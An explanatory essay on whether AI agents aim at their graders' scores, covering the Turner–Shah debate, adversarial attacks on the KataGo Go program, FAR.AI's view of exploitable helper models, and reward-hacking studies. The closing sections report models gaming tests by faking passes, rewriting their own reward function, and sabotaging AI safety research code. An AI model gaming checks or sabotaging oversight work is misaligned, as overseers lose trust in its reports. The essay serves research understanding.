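Turner applies the argument to a very careful grader for the diamond task. People with enhanced abilities spend 5,000 years thinking about a plan and then write down how many diamonds it would produce. He argues that some long sequence of commands would confuse these people so badly that they stopped early and wrote down a huge number. A program that simulates the next hundred years and counts diamonds would be wrong about some plans, and its definition of a diamond would probably also fit things that aren't diamonds. The actor doesn't have to break into a computer and change the score in either case. The grader could even be a mathematical function that the actor calculates for itself.

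A commenter replied that he would refuse to score any plan that he couldn't safely assess. Turner answered that deciding which plans to refuse is part of the same task, since the refusals also have to be right for every plan the actor might find. He accepted one exception, which is that a grader can't be fooled if it gives 1 to a single exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else. The designer of such a grader has already written the plan, so Turner limited his claim to goals that people couldn't have worked out how to reach themselves. For those goals, he was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

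### Valuing work and valuing a good evaluation

Turner illustrates the alternative with a deliberately unrealistic example, in which a mother who wants her son to work hard at school can change what he cares about. She can make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard.

While the boy is young, he behaves much the same whether he values hard work or his mother's good evaluations. But his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without realising it she rates a plan a little higher if it takes her son near the gym. A boy who wants good evaluations will start spending time there. As he gets cleverer, he studies how she judges plans and may discover that some strange scribbles on a blackboard would raise her rating from the usual 8 or 9 to 10 million. Somebody else could still trick a boy who values hard work, but he has no reason to look for the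 scribbles himself, because finding them wouldn't get any work done.

This argument concerns what a trained agent aims at, and it doesn't rule out using a grader to train one. Turner holds that an agent trained on reward need not come to want reward. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the reward only determines how the parameters change. For example, the policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained never received its score as an input. Each update strengthened whatever computation had produced the successful tokens.

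In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the habits that got the rubbish there, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but it has come to care about clearing rubbish, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for high reward, so it need not favour agents that want reward. For example, if a robot is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours wanting red objects as much as wanting reward. He also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

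Turner's argument covers only policy-gradient methods without a learned model of the world, and he accepts that an agent built to search for reward would pursue it. One critic called this class of methods narrow and largely obsolete, and claimed that language models and people do aim at reward. Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had assumed that a system early in training would have no concept of reward, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks training is more likely to strengthen an aim at reward than he believed in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't make it a system's main aim.

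### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how the mother would get a son who values hard work, since her training would contain errors too. She might end up with a boy who values difficult tasks and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. In the diamond case, a trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for making them, and the agent could come to value the pictures. It wouldn't be trying to fool anyone, but it would fill the world with pictures as efficiently as an agent that valued diamonds would fill it with diamonds.

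A commenter on Turner's side answered that designers who use a grader have to make the actor aim at the grader's scores and also need a grader that the actor can't fool. Designers who instil a value directly only have to make the agent aim at diamonds.

Shah thinks both problems have the same source, the difficulty of evaluating an AI's plans accurately. He argues that people who can't evaluate plans accurately will reward the wrong ones during training and so instil the wrong value, while anyone who can do so already has a good grader. He called this argument loose and conceded that an evaluator might be good enough to instil a value but not good enough to withstand an actor trying to exploit it.

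The disagreement depends on how much error each design can tolerate. Turner argues that values don't have to be exact. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school, whereas a single badly overrated plan can make the grader design fail. Shah replies that a grader doesn't have to be right everywhere either, as long as the particular actor can't exploit its mistakes. And an agent that values pictures of diamonds rather than diamonds has a different goal, which is a much larger error than a slight change of emphasis.

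Experiments with learned evaluators support Shah on one point, that avoiding agents that aim at a grader's score would not stop the grader's errors from affecting behaviour. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task, the policy came to write about half of its answers as lists because the reward models favoured lists. Training alone was enough to pass on this error, without the policy having to aim at the reward models' scores. These experiments don't measure how harmful such errors would be in a much more capable agent, so they can't show which design is safer.

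Shah also sees an advantage in the grader design. If people don't know whether they want diamonds or sapphires, a grader can give its highest score to a plan that helps them decide. If they instead try to instil a value directly, they have to choose which stones to reward during training.

### Planning against one's own estimates

Several commenters doubted that Turner's alternative avoids the problem. Any agent that plans has to compare plans somehow. Many designs, like LeCun's, search through predicted futures and rely on a critic to judge them. If the critic badly overrates some situation, the search will tend to find it, even if the designers intended the agent to care about diamonds rather than the critic's output.

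Turner answers that real planners don't search through all possible plans. He says he usually considers about three, which come from learned habits. An agent that can think about its own thinking can also choose which ideas to pursue. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that looking for plans that exploit mistakes in its own judgement would produce fewer diamonds, so it spends the time improving its methods. It may still choose an overrated plan by accident, but an actor that wants a high score has a reason to look for such plans, because a mistakenly high score still satisfies its goal.

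Turner sketched a program for an agent meant to make diamonds. The agent starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, and accepts the first one that increases its predicted number of diamonds. It repeats this until no change helps. Shah objected that this looks like an actor improving its plan against a grader. Turner disagreed, saying that the agent aims to make diamonds and the estimate only helps it choose between plans. They didn't agree on a definition that would settle which description was right.

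Considering only a few plans helps less than it seems to. If an agent's habits produce three plans, those habits came from training that may have selected plans an evaluator overrated. Shah similarly wrote that somebody still has to explain where the two or three plans come from. For example, the actor that Fujimoto and colleagues trained on fixed data proposed only one action at a time and still came to favour overrated actions.

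One commenter pointed out that people fall for scams, join cults and invent dangerous ideologies, even though each person considers few plans. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across bad ideas as often as a society does. Turner accepted this as evidence that such ideas are more common than he had thought, but he still expected an agent that tries to avoid them to be much safer than one with a reason to seek them out.

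### Searching for mistakes in a superhuman Go program

Researchers can use Go to test whether an evaluator that is excellent on average still has errors that a search can find. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The part that estimates the chance of winning is a critic, trained to predict the results of KataGo's games against itself.

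In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. While planning, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's response to a position, but it had no access to the network's parameters. The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer Go scoring rules. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

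The researchers then patched KataGo to block early passes and trained a new adversary. It learned to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then capture the whole ring. This adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and human amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned the same trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

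KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that exhibit the attack. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against them. The table combines their results with those from 2022, and the adversary may differ from row to row.

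| KataGo network | Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Early passes blocked | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | Training from attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Training from attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Training from attack positions, with new ones added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
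| Researchers' version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% result came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then prevent it from recapturing. Most of the other reliable attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against. KataGo's networks learned to handle each variation they had trained on without learning the general rule.

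The nine rounds of attack and defence resemble the repeated retraining of a reward model. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final version usually beat all earlier adversaries. But a newly trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 search steps, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat it too. The researchers now suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself.

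These results are strong evidence that a system can perform excellently on average and still make exploitable errors, even in a game with exact rules and a limited choice of moves. They also show that finding those errors can take far less computation than training the system. But more search and better training made KataGo harder to beat, so the results don't show that a secure evaluator is impossible.

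The attacks on KataGo are weaker evidence about whether a planner will fool itself. An opponent trained to find positions KataGo misjudges leads it into them, and KataGo doesn't look for them itself. Its planning even protects it, since the ring attack won less often as KataGo searched further. Its search can follow the exact rules of Go and discover that a promising position leads to a loss. An agent planning in the real world has to rely on a learned model, which may share its critic's mistakes. KataGo therefore fits Turner's description of an agent that others can trick but that doesn't want to trick itself.

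Training against a frozen reward model is a closer match to these experiments. The learner takes the place of the Go adversary, and its updates push it towards outputs that the reward model overrates. FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose researchers worked on both Go papers, makes this comparison in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The piece distinguishes a main system from the helper systems that train or check it. When a helper's feedback is the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting the helper. Neither system has to intend this, because the "adversary" may be just gradient descent.

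FAR.AI rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning from a learned reward and lower for imitation, where the main system only has to match examples. It acknowledges that the Go results may not carry over to other settings, but says its researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. It subjectively estimates a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that they never will. It is therefore most hopeful about training methods that still work when the helpers have exploitable errors.

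### What models want when they cheat

Turner argues that reward hacking by language models doesn't disprove his claim about motives, because the term covers two behaviours. A model may look for a way to pass a test without doing the task, for instance by writing the expected answers into its code. Or it may aim for the reward itself, and choose a reward without a finished task over a finished task without a reward. Turner's claim is about the second behaviour, and he thinks nearly all known cases are examples of the first. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could rewrite its own reward function and, by his count, did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

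An Anthropic study published in November 2025 gives better evidence about how reward shapes motives. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were known to allow such cheats. One cheat was to end the test program early with a signal that made every test appear to have passed. The graders were programs that ran tests on the model's code, so the study isn't about the errors of a learned evaluator.

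As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of trials. The programming rewards hadn't directly taught it to do this, and a goal of passing tests doesn't explain it well. When the researchers repeated the training and told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

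This supports Turner's view that reward doesn't determine what goals a model learns. Two models earned reward for the same cheats but generalised very differently, depending on how the instructions presented the cheating. It also supports Shah, because flawed rewards produced a model with worse tendencies than its trainers intended. The study can't show whether the model pursued reward for its own sake, since a model that aimed only to pass the tests would cheat in the same way.

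An agent might try to find out how its scorer works because it wants a high score, or because it is unsure what counts as completing its task. To tell which, researchers would have to give the agent a choice between getting a higher score and completing the task.
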